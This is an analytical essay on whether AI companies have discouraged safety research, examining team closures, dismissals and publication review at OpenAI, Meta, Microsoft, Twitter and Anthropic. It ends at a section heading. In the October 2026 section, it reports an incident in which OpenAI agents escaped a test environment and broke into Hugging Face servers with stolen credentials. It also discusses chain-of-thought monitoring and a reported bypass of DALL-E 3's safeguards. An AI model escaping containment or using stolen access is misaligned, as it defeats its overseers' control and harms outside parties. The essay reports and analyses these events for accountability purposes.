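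In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led it. The company pledged the team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web. Most experiments in the field consist of training and testing large models, so a team can run few of them without enough computing power.

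Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that managers had repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%.

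OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. That is far less than a fifth of what the company would own by 2027, and it might have planned to provide most of it later. Because OpenAI closed the team after ten months, there is no way to know whether it would have kept the promise.

It is also unclear whether Superalignment did worse than other teams. Chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, and managers presumably refused many requests from people working on products and new models. An internal record of each team's requests and approvals would settle this, but OpenAI hasn't released one. This case differs from the others because OpenAI had publicly pledged a set figure for the work and never publicly showed that it was meeting that pledge.

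John Schulman, another co-founder, took over work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, but wrote that lack of support for alignment research was not the reason and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. His account and Leike's could both be accurate, because Schulman described the company's general attitude and Leike described one team's access to chips. Anyone who cites Schulman's departure as evidence against OpenAI should also cite his explanation.

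### Departures and reorganised teams

Kokotajlo made the best-known estimate of how many safety staff left. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He thought they had given up one by one rather than acting together. He also described a chilling effect on publishing research about AGI risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what could be published.

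Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier and was by then one of its most prominent critics. That August, he and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to a California state senator that OpenAI's complaints about a proposed AI safety law "do not seem in good faith". His count of safety staff, which fell from 30 to 16, also depends on who qualifies, since people who test chatbots for harmful answers may not be included. He did not compare the fall with turnover elsewhere in the company. If OpenAI lost half of its other researchers over the same period, the fall would be weak evidence of a problem specific to safety, though losing that many people would disrupt the work whatever the cause.

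OpenAI has also closed or rearranged several teams:

| Team | Purpose | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | Dissolved in May 2024 | The work would continue across the research division |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Closed in October 2024 when its leader left | Other teams would take on its staff |
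| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Disbanded in early 2026 | Routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness | Measuring catastrophic risks from new models | Duties divided among other staff in August 2026, according to the Financial Times | OpenAI denies disbanding it |

The four OpenAI teams that the table lists as disbanded did not all do the same work. Mission Alignment's work was rather different from Superalignment's, although The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group of seven people whose task was to promote the company's mission. OpenAI moved them all to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Losing this group probably mattered less to technical safety research than losing Superalignment did.

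There is a dispute over whether OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness team amount to disbanding it. The team assessed whether new models could help people build biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, among other dangers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had handed responsibility for such areas to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

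OpenAI's reply is compatible with the arrangement the newspaper described. The company may consider several leaders who report to the head of safety to be a team, even if they are no longer grouped under their own manager. Some later accounts omit this distinction. For example, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) states as fact that OpenAI dissolved the team.

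Whether the change discourages the work depends mostly on things outsiders can't see, such as the number of people, their budgets and whether they can still delay a launch. Specialists who sit with model developers may hear about problems earlier, but they may also find it harder to refuse a manager whose main goal is to release the model. The change was reported in the same month as several senior departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety, the head of ethics and Achiam among those leaving, along with two commercial executives. It attributes the changes mainly to strategy, as co-founder Greg Brockman built a leadership team to win more business customers from Anthropic. Because commercial executives left too, the departures alone are poor evidence that OpenAI was removing people concerned with safety.

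### Publication review and economic research

Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) covered the October resignation of Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness at OpenAI. In his farewell essay, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people now reviewed its publications from different angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he considered important. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but said, "For me the constraints have become too much."

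Brundage is a credible witness because he knew the rules well and was not in a public dispute with his employer. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside industry. But he also gave other reasons for leaving, including a wish for more independence, and he didn't name a paper that the company had blocked. His account suggests that review had become burdensome for everyone who wrote about policy. It doesn't show that reviewers were stricter with unwelcome conclusions.

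That more serious allegation came from WIRED in December 2025. Four people close to the matter told the magazine anonymously that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy and preferred favourable findings. At least two members of the economic research team had left in recent months partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues when he left that the team faced a growing conflict between careful analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

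Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI releases the technology, it has to help solve the problems as well as publish research about them. A spokesperson told WIRED that the economists did rigorous work on how people use AI, including where disruption might arise. The spokesperson also said the company had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, in 2024.

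OpenAI's earlier publications are a useful comparison. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of US workers. The estimate was not reassuring, but exposure to AI is not the same as losing a job, and the finding was also good publicity for how useful the models might be. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published by Cunningham, Chatterji and colleagues in September 2025, drew on about 1.5 million conversations and found that most use had nothing to do with paid work. Few outsiders could have produced this valuable information, but it doesn't measure job losses, so its publication tells us little about how OpenAI would treat a paper that did.

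Of the evidence on OpenAI's publishing, the WIRED report comes closest to alleging selective suppression, but the evidence behind it is thinner than the evidence from Google in 2020. The report is stronger for having four sources, and because Cunningham wrote the message for colleagues rather than the press. But outsiders have no public drafts to compare and no rejected paper whose methods they could judge. An economist may also consider a finding important while a manager honestly considers it too uncertain to publish.

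Zoë Hitzig, another author of the study of ChatGPT's users, resigned in February 2026 and, in The New York Times, criticised the company's plans for advertising. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes several departures from AI companies that week, including hers. Her objection concerned a product decision, and she did not present it as a case of blocked research.

### Earlier dismissals

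In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning in AI models and had spent some time on safety. The company's reported reason was that they had disclosed confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The Decoder also describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman.

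Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast that he had asked three outside researchers to comment on a brainstorming document about safety. He said he considered the document harmless and had removed sensitive material from it. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that he had previously sent the board a memo about weak security, that HR had given him a warning for it, and that OpenAI had mentioned the memo when it fired him. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

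Neither the document nor OpenAI's file on him is public. Both sides seem to agree that he shared the document with outsiders, so they dispute whether its contents were secret and whether he was really punished for something else. The same two questions came up again in October 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an executive responsible for product safety policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any concern she had raised.

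### The October 2026 dismissals

The most recent case grew out of a security incident in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether people could lose control of AI systems, and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records. The researchers published a detailed report in late August.

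Three OpenAI employees are at the centre of the dispute. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for pacing.

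All three cared about whether AI models' reasoning can be monitored, a technical problem that put them at odds with the direction of AI development. Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, and a person or another program can check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Its monitorability, meaning how well it shows what the model is doing, can fall if developers change the model's design to improve its performance. Korbak had studied why monitorability dropped in OpenAI's Astra models, while Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it.

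On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra's design. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The company suspected the three researchers of passing details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. That month OpenAI's security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a set time.

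OpenAI fired all three on 1 October. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

### What the three researchers say

A week later the three posted an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They denied leaking to The Information and wrote that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. In the letter and in posts on X, a social network, each of them gave a separate account:

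- Korbak said a manager told him verbally that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR, without any details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He answered that he had never shared any. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
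- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't do so, and the executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The letter also mentions a rumour about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. The three wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they had been unable to respond.

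Their accounts name executives and IT requests that OpenAI could look up, which would be risky if they were inventing a defence. But their denial that they were the source for The Information leaves open what they told Greenblatt. Balesni also acknowledges sharing edited documents with outsiders, so any judgement of his case depends largely on whether he and OpenAI would agree about which details were sensitive.

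### What OpenAI says

OpenAI said in a fuller statement on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

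OpenAI didn't name a document, message or rule. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Its statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) added that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. "Beyond" suggests work with evaluators was at least part of the complaint, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard.

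OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo that it had circulated on 7 October, the day before the open letter appeared. In it, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Employers often have good reasons to say little about a dismissal, including the privacy of the people involved and the risk of a lawsuit. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security that autumn. Weeks earlier, according to Free Press Journal, police had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position may react severely to disappearing messages, whoever is using them.

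### Agreed facts and missing evidence

Some of the facts are undisputed. OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate its worst known security incident. Their jobs included talking to outside researchers, and OpenAI itself had invited METR and Redwood to look at confidential records. So OpenAI must have objected to the content, channel or extent of their contact with outsiders, not to the contact itself.

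Outsiders can't check what that was. If the app's disappearing-messages feature deleted the relevant chats, OpenAI may be unable to prove a leak and the researchers may be unable to disprove one. Using the feature is weak evidence of guilt, since many people turn it on for privacy. A company could still reasonably forbid it for work.

OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was working out its policies as it went along. Publishing the policies that applied in August, with dates, would help to settle this. It would still be necessary to know how OpenAI had treated any product-team engineer who discussed work on Signal or opened the wrong email, a comparison also missing from Margaret Mitchell's case at Google. Without that comparison, the evidence neither establishes nor rules out that OpenAI punished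 these three for their views on safety.

The case looks more clearly like discouragement if one sets motive aside. Safety researchers have to talk to outside evaluators more than most employees do. If they can't tell which conversations might cost them their jobs, it is sensible to have fewer of them. The three wrote in their letter that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang wrote on X: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

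The claimed chilling effect is plausible, but the evidence so far is mainly what the three say they have heard from former colleagues. No survey of OpenAI's staff has measured it. The 394 signatures on the July letter show that many employees were willing to criticise the pace of development where their employer could see it, but they signed before the dismissals. A similar letter now would be a better test, though few signatures could also mean that people had changed their minds.

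### Congress and the outside evaluators

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

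The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". That description is stronger than the public evidence supports, because the researchers deny disclosing anything confidential. Their main complaint is that OpenAI punished them for authorised work.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Nobody alleges that the company punished the two employees. But if the report is accurate, executives rejected a warning because of a deadline, and the warning turned out to be well founded.

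OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it announced that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but this has not happened. In September Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and in mid-November the company announced agreements with METR and three other embedded assessors. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

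## Cases at Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and Anthropic

Google and OpenAI may be unusual companies, and a few executives appear in most of their disputes. Cases from Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and Anthropic suggest that some of the same practices exist elsewhere, but several of these cases are about layoffs or business strategy more than research.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI at Facebook (now Meta), started a team in 2018 to study how the company's algorithms affected society. It later became the Responsible AI team. Karen Hao interviewed him, other staff and former employees for *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, which MIT Technology Review published in March 2021.

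Hao found that Facebook had steered the team towards work on bias, meaning whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. This focus left out how recommendation models spread misinformation and polarised users. The team built a useful tool, Fairness Flow, that let engineers compare a model's accuracy across groups. But a model can pass that kind of test and still recommend extremist groups to everybody. Other researchers at Facebook had repeatedly found that models trained to maximise engagement (clicks, comments and shares) pushed people towards more extreme views. Fixing this would have reduced engagement.

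A former Facebook researcher gave Hao two examples of how managers dealt with unwelcome work:

- His team found that users who posted melancholy content could easily end up seeing more and more of it. The team proposed changing the ranking for these users, but managers were reluctant to approve anything that reduced engagement. Pay and performance reviews depended on finishing projects, so staff learned to drop ideas that met resistance. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no record of the proposal.
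- Facebook's policy team blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it affected conservative users more than liberal ones. The Responsible AI team's own guidance said that such a difference could be fair if one group posted more misinformation.

Facebook had some good reasons to concentrate on bias. In 2019 the US housing department charged it with enabling discrimination in housing advertisements, and separate "integrity" teams already worked on misinformation. A company is also entitled to decide what a team works on. The link between pay and finished projects in Hao's account is more worrying, because it could discourage research without anybody forbidding it. The evidence for that link comes mostly from former employees, though, and one of them supplied both examples.

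In September 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had closed its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had split up its separate Responsible AI team, moving most members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI, and that the team's members would keep supporting this work across the company.

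Between those two reports, Meta laid off or announced plans to lay off about 21,000 people, so many people outside responsible AI were affected too. As with OpenAI's team closures, the effect on responsible AI work depends largely on whether the people who moved kept the time and authority to do their old work. Meta hasn't published figures on that.

### Meta's research on young users

The best documents on Meta concern research into the effects of social media and virtual reality on children and teenagers. Most of this research is more about platforms than AI, but it is useful here because it involves the same kind of employer and because courts forced Meta to hand over internal documents.

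In September 2025, four current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's virtual reality research, The Washington Post reported. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee. They said company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies of young people's safety.

According to the documents, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, politics, gender and race, soon after Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021. The company suggested that researchers involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege (the right to keep legal advice secret) would protect their communications. It also suggested describing findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". Google's sensitive topics review, introduced a year earlier, covered several of the same subjects.

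Sattizahn also said that a teenager in Germany told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality, and that a manager then ordered the recording and written records of the claim deleted. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That could explain deleting the recording, but it is less clear why the law would stop researchers from keeping an anonymous note of the claim.

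Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few selected examples. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety. That number, like Google's count of its responsible AI papers, makes a general ban implausible but does not show what lawyers removed or refused.

That October, Judge Yvonne Williams examined some of the lawyers' advice in a lawsuit that Washington, DC, had brought against Meta over harm to young users. Meta argued that privilege protected the relevant messages. Williams ruled that it did not, under an exception for legal advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. She cited messages in which lawyers told researchers to "block" or "button up" parts of their findings on teenagers' mental health, partly to limit the company's liability. Meta said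 that the messages were routine discussions between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

The ruling decided whether the city could use the messages as evidence, not whether Meta had defrauded anyone. Lawyers in most industries warn staff against careless statements that could be used in court. But the messages are stronger evidence than the testimony because they were written at the time by people who expected them to stay private.

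In November 2025, Reuters reported on an unsealed filing from a federal lawsuit by US school districts. The filing described Project Mercury, a 2020 study that Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta ended the project without publishing the result, and according to the filing it told staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the findings. One employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to what tobacco companies had done.

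Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That could be true, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they expect to feel better, they may report feeling better. It would help to know whether Meta published flattering studies with the same weakness, but the filing doesn't settle that, because the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote it and chose its quotations.

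### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer that Microsoft had laid off its entire Ethics and Society team, as part of a plan to cut 10,000 jobs. The team helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into specific features and limits. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven.

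Platformer had a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice president, explained the reorganisation. He told the team that Microsoft's top executives were putting great pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he couldn't, because of that pressure. He also said the work was not going away and more of it would move into product teams. The recording therefore confirms both that the push for speed was a reason for the change and that Microsoft described the change at the time as a transfer of work.

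The team had also warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could harm artists by imitating their styles. The team proposed blocking requests that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft started testing the tool in some countries without adopting the team's suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the concerns.

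Microsoft kept its other responsible AI staff. The Office of Responsible AI still set company-wide rules, and a committee of researchers still advised executives. In May 2023 the company said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. A year later it reported more than 400 people, more than half of them full-time. Microsoft compiled these figures and decided who counted, but they show no sign that it was abandoning the subject. Still, a central office that writes rules can't easily replace the group Microsoft lost, which worked with designers on specific products and could object before launch.

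### Shane Jones's warning about an image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft outside the responsible AI teams, had a more direct conflict with the company. He tested image generators in his own time, and in December 2023 he concluded that he had found a way around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. He reported this to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. When OpenAI didn't answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging its board to withdraw the model.

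Jones said his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter removed immediately. He deleted it and asked the lawyers for an explanation, but said he never received one. In January 2024 he described this in a letter to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He said the image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures even in response to harmless requests, and he asked Microsoft to withdraw it or at least change its rating as suitable for everyone.

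OpenAI and Microsoft both said the technique he reported did not bypass their safety systems. Microsoft added that it had internal channels for such reports and appreciated his efforts to test its products. Soon after CNBC published his account and some of the pictures, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had used.

Jones may have been wrong about the particular flaw in DALL-E 3 but right that the product made harmful pictures. Microsoft's later changes support the second claim. In the deleted letter, Jones said that a weakness existed but did not explain how to exploit it, so if his account of the order to delete it is accurate, Microsoft went further than security required. He still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to the regulator, so this was pressure on speech rather than a dismissal.

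### Twitter's machine learning ethics team

Twitter once seemed an exception. Rumman Chowdhury led its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, which published several findings that embarrassed the company. In 2021 the team confirmed that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using it. The team also helped publish a study of political posts in seven countries, which found that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of them.

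Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its 7,500 employees on 4 November. Press reports said he kept only one member of the ethics team. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

The team lost a larger share of its members than Twitter as a whole. If Twitter had laid off a random half of its staff, a team of 12 would have lost 11 or more members only about once in 300 tries. But companies often cut whole teams, and Twitter also closed or nearly closed its human rights, accessibility and communications teams. Yoel Roth, then its head of safety, said that the trust and safety department, which dealt with abuse and dangerous posts every day, had lost about 15% of its staff, far less than the company overall. A week later, Twitter also cut thousands of contractors, many of them content moderators.

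Musk most likely removed people whose work he considered inessential to running Twitter or making money. Such cuts would hurt responsible AI researchers badly even if nobody objected to their conclusions. Musk shared one of the team's aims, since he had promised to make Twitter's algorithm public and released part of its code in March 2023. No published evidence shows that he closed the team because of something it had found.

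The loss still mattered because Twitter had been one of the few large platforms that let its own researchers publish unflattering results about its main product. Their permission to publish depended on managers whom a new owner could replace in a week.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that criticism by people leaving AI companies had mostly concerned OpenAI. One exception was Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In his farewell letter he also mentioned constant pressure within the company to set aside what matters most, but he didn't describe any research that Anthropic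 had stopped.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data), resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that staff at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would behave as responsibly.

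Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he did not say it was fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested.

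Giving up those shares makes it less likely that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. His short stay limits what he could have seen. More importantly, he quit because he objected to what the company was building and how fast. He did not say that anyone had blocked a study, rewritten a paper or refused him computing power. Pretraining research is also not responsible AI work, since its main purpose is to make models more capable.

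The two kinds of complaint need different evidence. An employee can disagree completely with a company's plans and still be free to study and publish their dangers, and someone who supports the plans may find that lawyers have removed the main result from a paper. Coxon's resignation would be evidence of discouragement if the race he described took time or resources away from safety researchers, or made managers less willing to hear them. He predicted something like this but did not claim to have witnessed it.

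### The employees who agreed with him

Three people still working at Anthropic supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said he was writing in a personal capacity. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

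No reports have emerged of Anthropic punishing any of them. Hubinger evidently kept his job, since The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* still described him as head of alignment science on 26 November. Less is publicly known about what happened to Marks and Benton.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, largely agreed with them. On 12 September he published an essay that called for slower development. He wrote that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", as PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post. Paddo objected that Amodei had accepted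 Coxon's view of the problem but not the solution, because Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary and Amodei's essay ruled out halting training.

Amodei agreed, so the case is a fairly easy test of Anthropic's tolerance. The claim that AI could be catastrophic is close to the company's official position, and some of its co-founders had signed the July open letter on pacing. Some critics regard such warnings as advertising, because they make the products sound powerful. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence, since it concerned Anthropic's own progress and came about a month before the company hoped to go public. A harder test would be how Anthropic treats an employee who publishes a specific finding that its managers dispute.

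Anthropic does publish some unflattering research about its own models. Its *Alignment* page lists a report from 9 October 2026 on unintended actions that Claude took during tests and internal use, as well as an assessment of cybersecurity incidents. This counts against the idea that Anthropic suppresses all embarrassing results. But some of these incidents affected outside organisations, which could have revealed them anyway, and a list of published reports doesn't show whether managers held others back.

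### Disagreement between staff and management in November 2026

On 24 November, Axios published a second *Scoop* on the subject (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

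An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

Mills had enough sources that they are unlikely to be only a few malcontents. But the article does not give separate numbers for the two companies or for safety staff, and it attributes the complaint about out-of-touch executives only to employees of "frontier" AI companies. It is therefore not a measure of opinion at Anthropic.

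The report is also mainly about strategy, and nobody in it describes a cancelled project or a rejected paper. Managers who listen to a safety researcher's objection and overrule it have not necessarily discouraged the research, though researchers who are always overruled may reasonably stop objecting. The sources' anonymity is only weak evidence of fear, because employees who discuss unreleased models with a journalist are probably breaking a confidentiality agreement, which is a reason to stay anonymous whatever the atmosphere at work.

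### The limits of case reports

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The 2020 drafts at Google show that managers at a large AI company have had mentions of harms removed from a paper, and the messages in the Washington lawsuit show that Meta's lawyers advised researchers to limit what they wrote about harm. Cases also show how discouragement works, which a survey might miss. For example, few people would guess from a company's published rules that it might ask researchers to involve lawyers so that their results could stay secret.

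Individual cases reveal very little about how often managers obstruct responsible AI work. At a company with 350 responsible AI staff, about as many as Microsoft had in 2023, one of them might complain to a newspaper. The story would be the same whether managers had obstructed only that person or 50 people, 49 of whom kept quiet.

The people who talk to journalists are also not typical employees. Some want to change company policy or the law, as the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter did. Others are involved in a lawsuit or are defending their reputations after a dismissal, like Timnit Gebru and the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. Speaking publicly is easier for people who have savings and a good chance of finding another job. Someone whose visa depends on the employer, or a contractor who tests chatbots for an hourly wage, has much more to lose. Public cases therefore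 over-represent senior and well-known researchers, and people with a strong grievance or sense of mission.

This selection can overstate or understate the problem. Employees who stayed silent may have been treated worse than those who spoke, or may have had no trouble at all. News outlets rarely report that a manager approved a critical paper without changes. Because companies say little about dismissals, public accounts often contain much more detail from the dismissed employee than from the company.

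The publicity a resignation gets is a poor guide to its strength as evidence of discouragement. Lichtenberg compared several resignation posts and found that Coxon's had more than 100 million views within days, Jan Leike's in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about 1 million. Leike's complaint about computing power bears directly on discouragement, while Coxon alleged nothing similar. Preparation may have helped Coxon's post spread. paddo notes that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, which suggests that he had arranged the timing with the newspaper. Such planning is normal for anyone who wants to spread a message, and it doesn't make the message less true.

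Multiple articles about one case can also rely on the same evidence. The New Voice of Ukraine based its account of the November dispute on the Axios article, so counting both would count the same interviews twice. It also reported Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% as a "nonzero chance".

Lawsuits avoid some of these problems because a court can order a company to produce messages from people who would never have contacted a journalist. But plaintiffs' lawyers look for the most damaging messages, so a company's ordinary decisions, including cases where its lawyers read a worrying study and left it unchanged, mostly remain private.

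## Company rules, contracts and whistleblower law

Outsiders can read a company's published rules without waiting for a dispute.

### What companies publish about raising concerns

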